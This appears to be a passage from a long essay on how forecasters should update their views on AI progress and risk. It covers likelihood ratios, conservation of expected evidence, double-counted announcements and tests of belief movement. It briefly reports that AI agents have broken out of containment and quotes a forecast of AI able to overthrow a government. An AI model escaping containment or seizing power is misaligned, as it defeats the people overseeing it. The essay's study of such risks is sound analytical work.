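Some people record a trigger, an event that would change their minds, instead of a likelihood. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It found a smooth starting flow that breaks down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on when to panic about AI takeover: when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Prize Problems. Now that such things have happened, he complains of a "shell game" in which people claim that nobody ever doubted AI could do this, and name some new feat that would really impress them. He replies "No backsies", meaning that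 people should not change the standard after it has been met.

Naming an event that would change your forecast amounts to stating a likelihood ratio. Suppose that in 2006 someone gave a 5% chance to AI transforming the world by 2050. Suppose they also thought AI had a 60% chance of solving a Prize Problem by 2026 if that transformation was coming, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 12, so if AI does solve one by 2026, they should raise their forecast from 5% to 39%. If they stay at 5%, they have changed the ratio to 1 without saying so.

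A person can have honest reasons to lower the ratio, such as discovering that the feat required less than they had assumed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Prize Problem without being able to do either. He means this as a reason to be impressed, but a sceptic can use it to argue that Prize Problems were a poor test of general ability.

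The sceptic then has to apply the change consistently. Under the original likelihoods, the 5% would have fallen to about 2% if all the problems had remained unsolved. Anyone who decides that a solution is not evidence must also stop treating the lack of one as reassuring. The corrected likelihood ratio is also unlikely to be exactly 1, and even a ratio of 3 would raise 5% to 14%.

Aaronson is describing a group from memory, so the people who are unimpressed today may not be the ones who said what would change their minds. A dated commitment would remove this doubt, but it would also need to define what counts as a solution, because people as well as AI made crucial contributions to the proof, and the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force remains open.

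### Asking about results that don't exist yet

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with some experience of forecasting AI to say in advance how they would react to particular test results. They also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029.

The researchers measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a model uses twice as much computing power as an older one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

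Participants gave one forecast with no conditions and others on the supposition that AI had reached some milestone by 2027:

| Median forecast of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Implied likelihood ratio | 1.03 | 2.5 |

The last row follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, but it is approximate because the medians in a column may come from different people. It shows that forecasters can reveal a likelihood ratio without estimating it directly, by giving one forecast with the evidence and one without it.

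The gap between the groups' forecasts shrank from 12 points to 2.5, so METR concluded that this one result would resolve most of their disagreement. Nearly all the movement would come from the superforecasters. By conservation of expected evidence, they should also lower their forecasts if AI fails to reach the milestone. If they gave AI a 30% chance of reaching it, their forecast should fall from 8% to just under 4% after a failure.

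Other results would not resolve the disagreement between the groups. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every such event, and the experts' was above 18%. When they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the gap remained.

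Participants' written reasons suggest why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split. So the two groups were partly imagining different scenarios, even though they had read the same question.

METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were 18 participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also recorded how people thought they would react, and if Aaronson is right about the shell game, some of them will react less than they predicted when the result arrives.

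### Finding the questions that matter

METR's pilot used milestones that the researchers had chosen. In an earlier project, from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds. It interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and built "conditional trees", simplified networks of events that affect the probability of a final outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions on nearer events, such as whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030.

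Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction given each possible answer, and the researchers calculated how informative each question was. On average, the tree questions closing in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot. One simple measure is how many percentage points the answer will move the forecast on average. The table applies this measure to a forecaster who starts at 8%, like the median superforecaster in METR's pilot. All the figures except the 8% and the 18% are invented.

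| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI outdo people on month-long projects? | 30% | 18% | 3.7% | 6.0 points |
| Will AI pass a test that almost everyone expects it to pass? | 90% | 8.3% | 5.3% | 0.5 points |
| Will something spectacular and very unlikely happen? | 1% | 60% | 7.5% | 1.0 points |

The ninefold advantage is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025), but it depends on eight people's judgments of how they would update. The popular questions were also a rather weak comparison, because people don't pick them for their bearing on extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public. The series runs until 2100, so some of these questions may be of little use to anyone who has to decide soon.

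### Unreliable reports

Forecasters usually learn about an event from a report, which may be wrong. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if a hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing the event would give a likelihood ratio of 90. Now suppose the forecaster sees only a report, which always appears if the event happened but also appears 10% of the time when it did not:

- If the hypothesis is true, the report appears with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.91.
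- If the hypothesis is false, it appears with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109.

The ratio is 0.91 / 0.109, or about 8. Even a 1% false-report rate would halve the original ratio, to about 45. However decisive the event would be, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false-report rate, which is 10 when that rate is 10%.

The same news can be reliable on one point and doubtful on another. OpenAI checked the Navier–Stokes proof with Lean, so the theorem is very unlikely to be false. It is less clear how much of the work AI did. Aaronson notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account of his own and a colleague's role differs substantially from OpenAI's. A forecaster who uses this news to judge what AI can do without help is relying on the disputed part.

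People's reports of their own productivity are also unreliable. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He could have reported a fivefold speedup, but that would have been true only of those eight hours. He also suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive would not say they were 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. Such exaggeration can occur whether or not AI is transforming research, so these reports can't provide a high likelihood ratio.

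Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, saying that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Outsiders can't see that material, so they have to update on METR's judgment instead of the evidence itself. If they think evaluators in METR's position would reach such a conclusion one time in ten when it was false, the likelihood ratio is at most 10, even if the hidden evidence is overwhelming.

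### Successes without failures

An accurate report of a success can still mislead if nobody reports the failures. Suppose a company tries its model on 200 open problems and announces only that it has solved one. A forecaster wants to know whether the model can solve one such problem in ten or one in a hundred. At least one success is almost certain at the higher rate, but it also has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, at the lower rate. The announcement therefore favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. A full count of 20 solved out of 200 would have left almost no doubt about which of the two rates was right.

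Announcements of AI discoveries in mathematics are weaker evidence because companies can choose which results to announce and when. Patel describes hundreds of important results and says that OpenAI uses them to promote future models. Hundreds of successes are impressive, but they don't show how often a model succeeds unless we also know how many attempts were made.

The Prize Problems are better evidence, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them long before anyone could know which ones would suit AI. Six were open at the start of 2026. A model that tried all six would have a 47% chance of solving at least one if its success rate were one in ten, and a 6% chance if it were one in a hundred. At least one success would therefore favor the higher rate by a factor of 8, much more than a success picked from 200 attempts would. Forecasters should still take the effort into account, because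 Aaronson puts the cost of computing the Navier–Stokes solution at $15 million or more, so few people could get such a result by simply asking a model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a forecast from 20% to 43%, but counting it three times raises the forecast to 87%. Forecasters can easily do this by accident when the same evidence reaches them in different forms.

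To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the forecaster should ask how probable each new item is under each hypothesis, given everything already counted. On the day METR published its assessment, Scripps News ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Once METR had published, a news story about the assessment was nearly certain whether METR was right or wrong, so the story's likelihood ratio is about 1 for anyone who has read the original.

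Two different results can also provide some of the same evidence. Anyone surprised by GPT-4 in 2023 should have updated then. Given GPT-4, later papers showing new ways to steer it were much less surprising, so they warranted a smaller update, and sometimes none.

Other people's opinions are harder to weigh. A commenter on the essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* imagines someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief but can't evaluate their evidence. Each announcement justifies a small update. But if these people all relied on the same evidence, the listener can easily become more confident than it warrants, and should then undo some of the updating.

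### The announcements of November 2026

Forecasters faced this problem in the weeks after METR's assessment. On November 13, Patel said that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and would match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. Three days later he released an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

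A reader who followed the subject would have seen at least five prominent people or groups sound the alarm in eleven days. But they were closely connected:

| Date | Who | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| November 6 | Cotra | Works at METR, though not on this assessment; thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| November 10 | Lifland and colleagues | Call METR's assessment their "single biggest source" |
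| November 12 | Davidson | Discusses what to conclude from METR's assessment |
| November 13 | Patel | Cites METR first among his evidence of acceleration; thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project |
| November 16 | Christiano | Mowshowitz lists his forecasts among the reactions to METR |

Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety and the rationalist community have "coalesced" around the same views about superintelligence.

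These announcements still have some value. Cotra and Davidson understand the subject well, and their reactions help show what METR's findings imply. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's limited ability to learn on the job made it less useful, so his change of mind is more informative than an enthusiast's agreement would be. Suppose a reader starts at 20% and gives METR's assessment a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reader gives Cotra's and Patel's posts a ratio of 1.2 each, for their own judgment and other evidence, the probability rises to 52%. Giving each post a ratio of 3, as if it were new evidence as strong as METR's, would raise it to 87%.

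Selection makes the problem worse, since people who change their minds have more reason to write about it than people who don't. Tadepalli calls the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had dismissed because they thought its unreleased models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal models kept a company ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Instead its public models caught up, which he takes as evidence that help from AI isn't yet critical to progress.

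The sceptics' evidence overlaps too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the *AI 2027* scenario implies task lengths more than 100 times those the companies report for real work. Some of the company data comes from the same OpenAI publication as the survey that Tadepalli used to argue for a small speedup. The task lengths and the survey are different data, so together they are worth more than either alone, but a flaw in how OpenAI studied its own staff could affect both.

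### What Patel and Erdil thought the evidence showed

Besides METR's assessment, progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Prize Problem in 2026. He thinks AI research suits current systems even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want more efficient training or smarter models, which they can measure. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

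One critic objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also argues that advances in AI tend to be general. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation and is now the design behind today's language models. So he expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to produce AI that is good at nearly everything.

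Narayanan looked at the same Anthropic chart in September and saw no sign that superintelligence was near. Companies where AI writes almost all the code still need software engineers, and their output has risen only moderately. He expects the same in research, with AI doing every task that people can specify and people doing the work in between. In his view, we should expect about the same rise on the chart with or without an intelligence explosion, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

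Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also remained unconvinced. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, released on November 27, his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In 2025 Patel asked Erdil why full automation of remote work would take another 30 years, which would put it in the mid-2050s. If he means roughly the same thing by full automation now, his date has probably moved about 15 years earlier as well.

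Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a great deal once AI has automated AI research. Without much more computing power or data, that would require each improvement in AI to make the next one easier to find, many times over. Erdil's main disagreement with him is about this feedback loop. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in it. METR measured an acceleration that has already happened, and it could continue for a long time or soon stop. If long and short accelerations are about equally likely to begin with a doubling, METR's result is little help in telling which kind this is. Patel relies on the same feedback loop when he argues that automated research will compress many years of progress into one.

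Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% are not very far apart. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. Comparing their predictions for 2027 with what happens should provide some evidence. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 on Kokotajlo's view and a 5% chance on Erdil's. If it arrives that year, the likelihood ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10, in favour of Kokotajlo's view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95% over 50%, or 1.9, in favour of Erdil's. A reader who began with even odds between the two views would give 91% to Kokotajlo's in the first case and 66% to Erdil's in the second. If companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development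 during the year, its failure to arrive would be weaker evidence for Erdil's view.

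## What a series of forecasts reveals about the forecaster

Forecasts of when AI will match people have mostly moved earlier since 2022. The forecasting group Samotsvety moved its estimates considerably earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and by February 2026 the crowd on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* expected the first such system in April 2033. Some people see a drift like this as a sign of bad reasoning, because forecasters who could tell which way their estimates would move should have changed them at once.

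Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint in April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters moved their date for a weak form of general AI about five years earlier. He wrote that to be a slightly better Bayesian is to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" while your own forecast wanders at random. In May the date moved about another five years earlier, and he made a similar remark. The pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) quoted both remarks in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* and argued that Yudkowsky had not earned the right to make them.

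### Today's forecast as an average of later ones

Yudkowsky's complaint relies on conservation of expected evidence, which takes two lines to derive. A claim H can be true together with some piece of evidence E, or true without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The second line only rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability, and its right-hand side is the weighted average of the two possible posteriors.

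Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled after someone denounced her, her accusers said this proved her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. But if fleeing makes guilt more likely, staying must make it less likely.

### Worrying now about the next model

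In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to fear of AI. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about an AI catastrophe when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But anyone who can predict that the next model will impress and frighten them should be more worried today.

In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model still feels abstract, and the same person might guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would take them only to 20%. That gives a forecast of 18%. They would also agree that, if such a model appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe,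 because they expect to value the ticket at $20. When the model arrives, they value the ticket at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these estimates imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to feel that the risk was higher than that.

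The argument works only for people who trust their later judgment. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later judgment about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then. He applies this in both directions, so feeling calmer after seeing the technology would also count as evidence.

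The rule also limits the chance forecasters can give to becoming much more worried. Suppose a forecaster at 10% thinks there is a 60% chance of being at 20% on a given future date. Even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 12%, above the current 10%. Forecasters should therefore give at most a 50% chance to their probability doubling, and in general at most a 1/x chance to its growing to x times its current value. This limit also applies to the chance of *ever* reaching that level, because the average would still have to equal the current forecast if the forecaster stopped updating on the day they reached it.

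The limit is loose for moderate forecasts. Someone at 15%, as Greenblatt was in August 2025, can be up to 58% sure of one day reaching 26%. The limit is much stricter for people who are nearly certain. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in five million, so he should have seen at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of evidence ever moving him to 1%. If a good new model would be enough to move him that far, he must have thought such a model almost impossible. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

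### Drifting without a mistake

Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, replied to Yudkowsky that the rule constrains only the average of a person's later forecasts, so rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won. They can be 99% sure that their forecast will rise, but it will rise by only one point, and a 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances this.

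Questions with deadlines produce this pattern all the time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a serious AI accident will shut down a power grid within two years, and thinks it is equally likely to happen at any time. The chance of getting through both years without one is 70%, so the chance of getting through either year is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. If the first year passes quietly, the forecast for the remaining year should be about 16%:

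| Share of the time gone, with no event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One quarter | 23% |
| One half | 16% |
| Three quarters | 9% |

The forecaster knows from the start that the forecast will probably fall every week. They still can't begin at 16%, because there is also a 16% chance that the accident happens in the first year and takes the forecast to 100%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 16%, or about 30%, which matches the original forecast. A forecaster who still says 30% after a quiet first year has in effect doubled their estimate of the danger per month.

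Scott Alexander once wondered about a Metaculus forecast on a military occupation that had fallen almost every day. If a share price did that for twenty days, he wrote, someone should have started betting against it. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether Metaculus forecasts were generally slow to move, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters were slow to react, a rise on one day would tend to be followed by another the next day. Across all the questions, rises tended instead to be followed by small falls, probably because forecasts on questions with few participants were noisy. The most popular questions did show slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of roughly 0.1), but it disappeared after two days. These results are reassuring about Metaculus in general, though a test over a few days could miss forecasters who take years to absorb an idea.

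### When dates move earlier

Deadline decay can't explain why forecast dates for general AI have moved earlier. Each year that passes without general AI rules out the earliest dates, which on its own pushes a forecast later. But forecasters usually publish a median date, and conservation of expected evidence (the rule that the average probability a forecaster expects to hold after new evidence must equal their current one) doesn't apply to medians. A forecaster who updates correctly can therefore expect their median to move in a particular direction.

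Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that AI will arrive in 2030 and a 55% chance that it will arrive in 2050. Their median is 2050. If they expect to learn next month which date is right, there is a 45% chance that their median will move twenty years earlier and no chance that it will move later. On average they expect it to move nine years earlier, even though they have made no mistake. The expected change is zero for their mean date, 2041, and for their probability that AI will arrive by 2030. The probability for a fixed year is therefore a better test of how well a forecaster reasons than the median date.

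A long run of changes in one direction is still some evidence of slow updating, since slow forecasters produce such runs more often than good ones do. The second change in 2022 may have had a better cause. In a comment on Jotto999's post, one Metaculus forecaster explained why he had moved from 2034 to 2026. The question required a single system that could handle both language and a video game, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one until DeepMind released Gato, which did both kinds of task. He had learned something about what laboratories would choose to build, so he had more reason to make a large change than people who were surprised only by the technology.

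A forecaster can be worse than the crowd even if the crowd usually moves towards their forecasts. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd says 90%, correctly, and an overconfident person says 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the crowd moves towards that person's forecast nine times. On the tenth question, the person is badly wrong. The overconfident forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the crowd's 0.090.

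Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no forecast that anyone could score in this way. A track record needs many numerical forecasts, recorded in advance, on questions with clear answers. Yudkowsky replied that he had implicitly predicted another large change by asking what Metaculus's forecast would be in three years, and that the change came within a month. The commenter artifex answered that this was easy to predict. Artifex gave an 80% chance that, at some point in the next three years, the forecast date for general AI would move five years earlier, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both soon happened, as the date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038.

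### When worry should rise

A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, as evidence for their view accumulates. So Carlsmith treats steadily growing worry as a warning sign. He allows an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace.

You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict this rise even though you think you will probably survive.

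Someone who expects general AI within decades, and thinks it carries a small risk, will probably become more worried as it approaches and less worried once it has arrived safely. This assumes they can't learn beforehand how dangerous it will be. If research on today's models can show whether later ones will be safe, good news may reduce their worry before general AI arrives.

Even then, the estimate in the boat example can rise by at most two percentage points, so someone who sees no sign and jumps to 50% must have learned something else or started with the wrong numbers. By the same reasoning, news that advanced AI was certain to arrive could raise Carlsmith's 5% only to about 8%. He more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it. He allows that he may have seen enough worrying evidence to justify this, but he suspects that the first number was too low. In that case, he thinks it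 is best to say "oops" and adopt the better number instead of keeping the estimate low to look consistent.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Someone who can't judge the evidence can still check whether a forecaster's revisions are consistent with Bayes' rule. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares a forecast's movement with the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

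The proof needs only conservation of expected evidence. When a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average value of q must be p, so the right-hand side averages zero at every step, and therefore over any number of steps.

In one of their examples, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

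Now take a forecaster who says 10%, then 30%, 20% and 60%:

- Movement: 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.40² = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.21
- Uncertainty at the start: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- Uncertainty at the end: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The forecaster's uncertainty has risen by 0.15, when it should have fallen by 0.21, the amount the forecast moved. Excess movement is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty, which is 0.21 − (−0.15) = 0.36.

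This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. The two quantities are equal only on average, and a good forecaster at 10% can have up to a one in six chance of reaching 60%. If this question is one of those cases, the excess is bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a Bayesian who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 1.64 by the time the question is settled. This forecaster's total can't exceed 0.57 if the forecast doesn't change again before then. For someone who starts at 50%, the limit is about 2.07, and passing it takes six swings between 20% and 80%.

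Too little movement in a single series is even weaker evidence. If nothing happened, the power-grid forecast would fall from 30% to zero in tiny steps, with almost no movement but a fall in uncertainty of 0.21. Across many such questions, the large jumps when accidents do happen make up the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty.

With enough series, the averages become informative. A perfect Bayesian would have a ratio of 1. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to volunteers' geopolitical forecasts from 2011 to 2014, to a website's running estimates of who would win baseball games, and to prices on the betting exchange Betfair.

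| Forecasts | Number of events | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers | 291 | 1.20 |
| Baseball algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair prices | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Random reporting errors could explain all of the excess only if they were implausibly large, typically about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Among people who forecast often, those who moved too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). Overreacting to news and neglecting base rates both cause too much movement, while underreacting and clinging to a first impression cause too little. Augenblick and colleagues later found that people overreact to weak evidence, which would explain the volunteers' excess movement if most of their news was weak.

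Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is right about the world, since someone who consistently misunderstands AI can pass by revising in line with that misunderstanding. The test also can't be applied to a list of expected arrival dates alone. A ten-year change may be large for someone who was sure of the date to within two years and minor for someone who thought any time this century was possible, so the forecaster has to state the spread as well. The squared changes in the mean date should then add up, on average, to the fall in variance. Someone who starts with a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100, which allows for four changes of five years before they know the answer.

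### How often to move by a point

Thomas Kwa used the same arithmetic to argue that people should change their forecasts of AI catastrophe more often than they might think. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, he imagines someone who starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until they reach 0% or 100%. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 and each step adds 0.0001 to movement, so they need 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week. Kwa expects the real frequency to be lower, because evidence comes in bursts and most people don't start at 50%. He still thinks an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

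A reader named Lawrence objected that this depends on the size of the steps. Someone who moves ten points at a time needs only 25, because each step uses up as much uncertainty as a hundred one-point steps. In an extreme case, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe, which would come without warning and is equally likely at any time in the next ten years. Their forecast falls by about a tenth of a point a week and never moves by a whole point at once unless the catastrophe occurs.

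The two discussed it and largely agreed. Some models imply changes of one percentage point in most weeks and others don't, but the case with no warning at all is unrealistic for a well-informed person. I. J. Good observed that people can hardly feel a difference of one deciban, about six points near 50%, so few could probably make one-point changes reliably anyway. Kwa and Lawrence advise against trying to make a change every week because this encourages people to fixate on individual news stories. In the tournament data too, forecasters who revised often were more accurate, but making their revisions smaller would not have improved their accuracy.

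The calculation is more useful for spotting too much movement. One commenter's forecast of catastrophe often moved by five percentage points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a person should need about 100 such moves to reach certainty, or ten a year if the question takes ten years to resolve. The commenter concluded that they were updating too much. Mood may be part of the reason. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well and on others the whole argument seems far-fetched. Grace suggests that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

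### What to check in a forecast log

A forecaster can run most of these checks with a spreadsheet that records the date, the question, the probability and the reason for each change. The most useful entry is one made before expected news. For example, you might think there is a 60% chance that the next major model will beat the trend, and that the chance of automated AI research by 2029 is 30% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. Your current forecast should then be 24%. If you recorded 18%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and you can find out which before the model appears.

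For questions with deadlines, each entry can be compared with the forecast that the passage of time alone would produce. A forecast that has stayed at 30% for a year may mean that worrying news has offset the effect of the quiet months, or that you forgot to update it. You should be able to tell which from the reasons you recorded. If rises still tend to follow rises after you allow for the passage of time, you are probably taking in news too slowly.

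Once questions have closed, add the outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100% and compare total movement with total starting uncertainty. This log is invented, and its last question uses the series from above:

| Question | Forecasts and outcome | Movement | Starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill leaves committee | 20%, 30%, 10%, no | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Model passes a benchmark | 60%, 70%, 50%, yes | 0.30 | 0.24 |
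| New chip export rule | 30%, 20%, 10%, no | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory pauses a release | 10%, 30%, 20%, 60%, no | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The ratio is 1.37, which looks like overreaction. Without the last question it would be 0.64, which looks like underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on their statistical test only when total movement is at least 3, or, for settled questions, when the starting uncertainties add up to at least 3. This log would need about 17 questions like these to reach that threshold. You can check some questions weekly and others twice a year, because the equality holds over any interval. Related questions are a problem, though, because a single surprising model can lead you to change ten forecasts about AI progress on the same day, and you learn little more about your habits from those ten changes than from one.

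## How forecasters revised their views of AI capabilities, 2022 to 2026

Few people keep a forecast log long enough for these checks, so the best evidence about AI forecasters comes from tournaments and surveys. Most forecasters between 2022 and 2026 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. That alone doesn't show that they updated badly, because someone can start with too low an estimate and still revise it exactly as Bayes' rule requires. It's also possible to start with an accurate estimate and then ignore new evidence. To distinguish poor starting estimates from poor updating, researchers need forecasts from the same people before and after something happened.

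### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT, its tournament on existential risks, to see whether people could change each other's minds. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants forecast questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers awarded prizes for the best reasons. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

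*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but seems to have swapped the two figures. It lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, and 9 in climate. These add up to 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters.

After four months, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median expert put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

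As with Clark and Greenblatt, Bayes' rule doesn't require people who share the same evidence to converge. But the considered opinion of a well-informed opponent is also evidence, and participants seem to have given it very little weight. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this description, since their forecasts were particularly extreme only for the long run.

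Superforecasters moved closer to one another during the tournament on when to expect "advanced AI". Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their median estimates shrank by 38%. Among AI experts it grew by 35%, though only nine of them gave a date. The final median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts.

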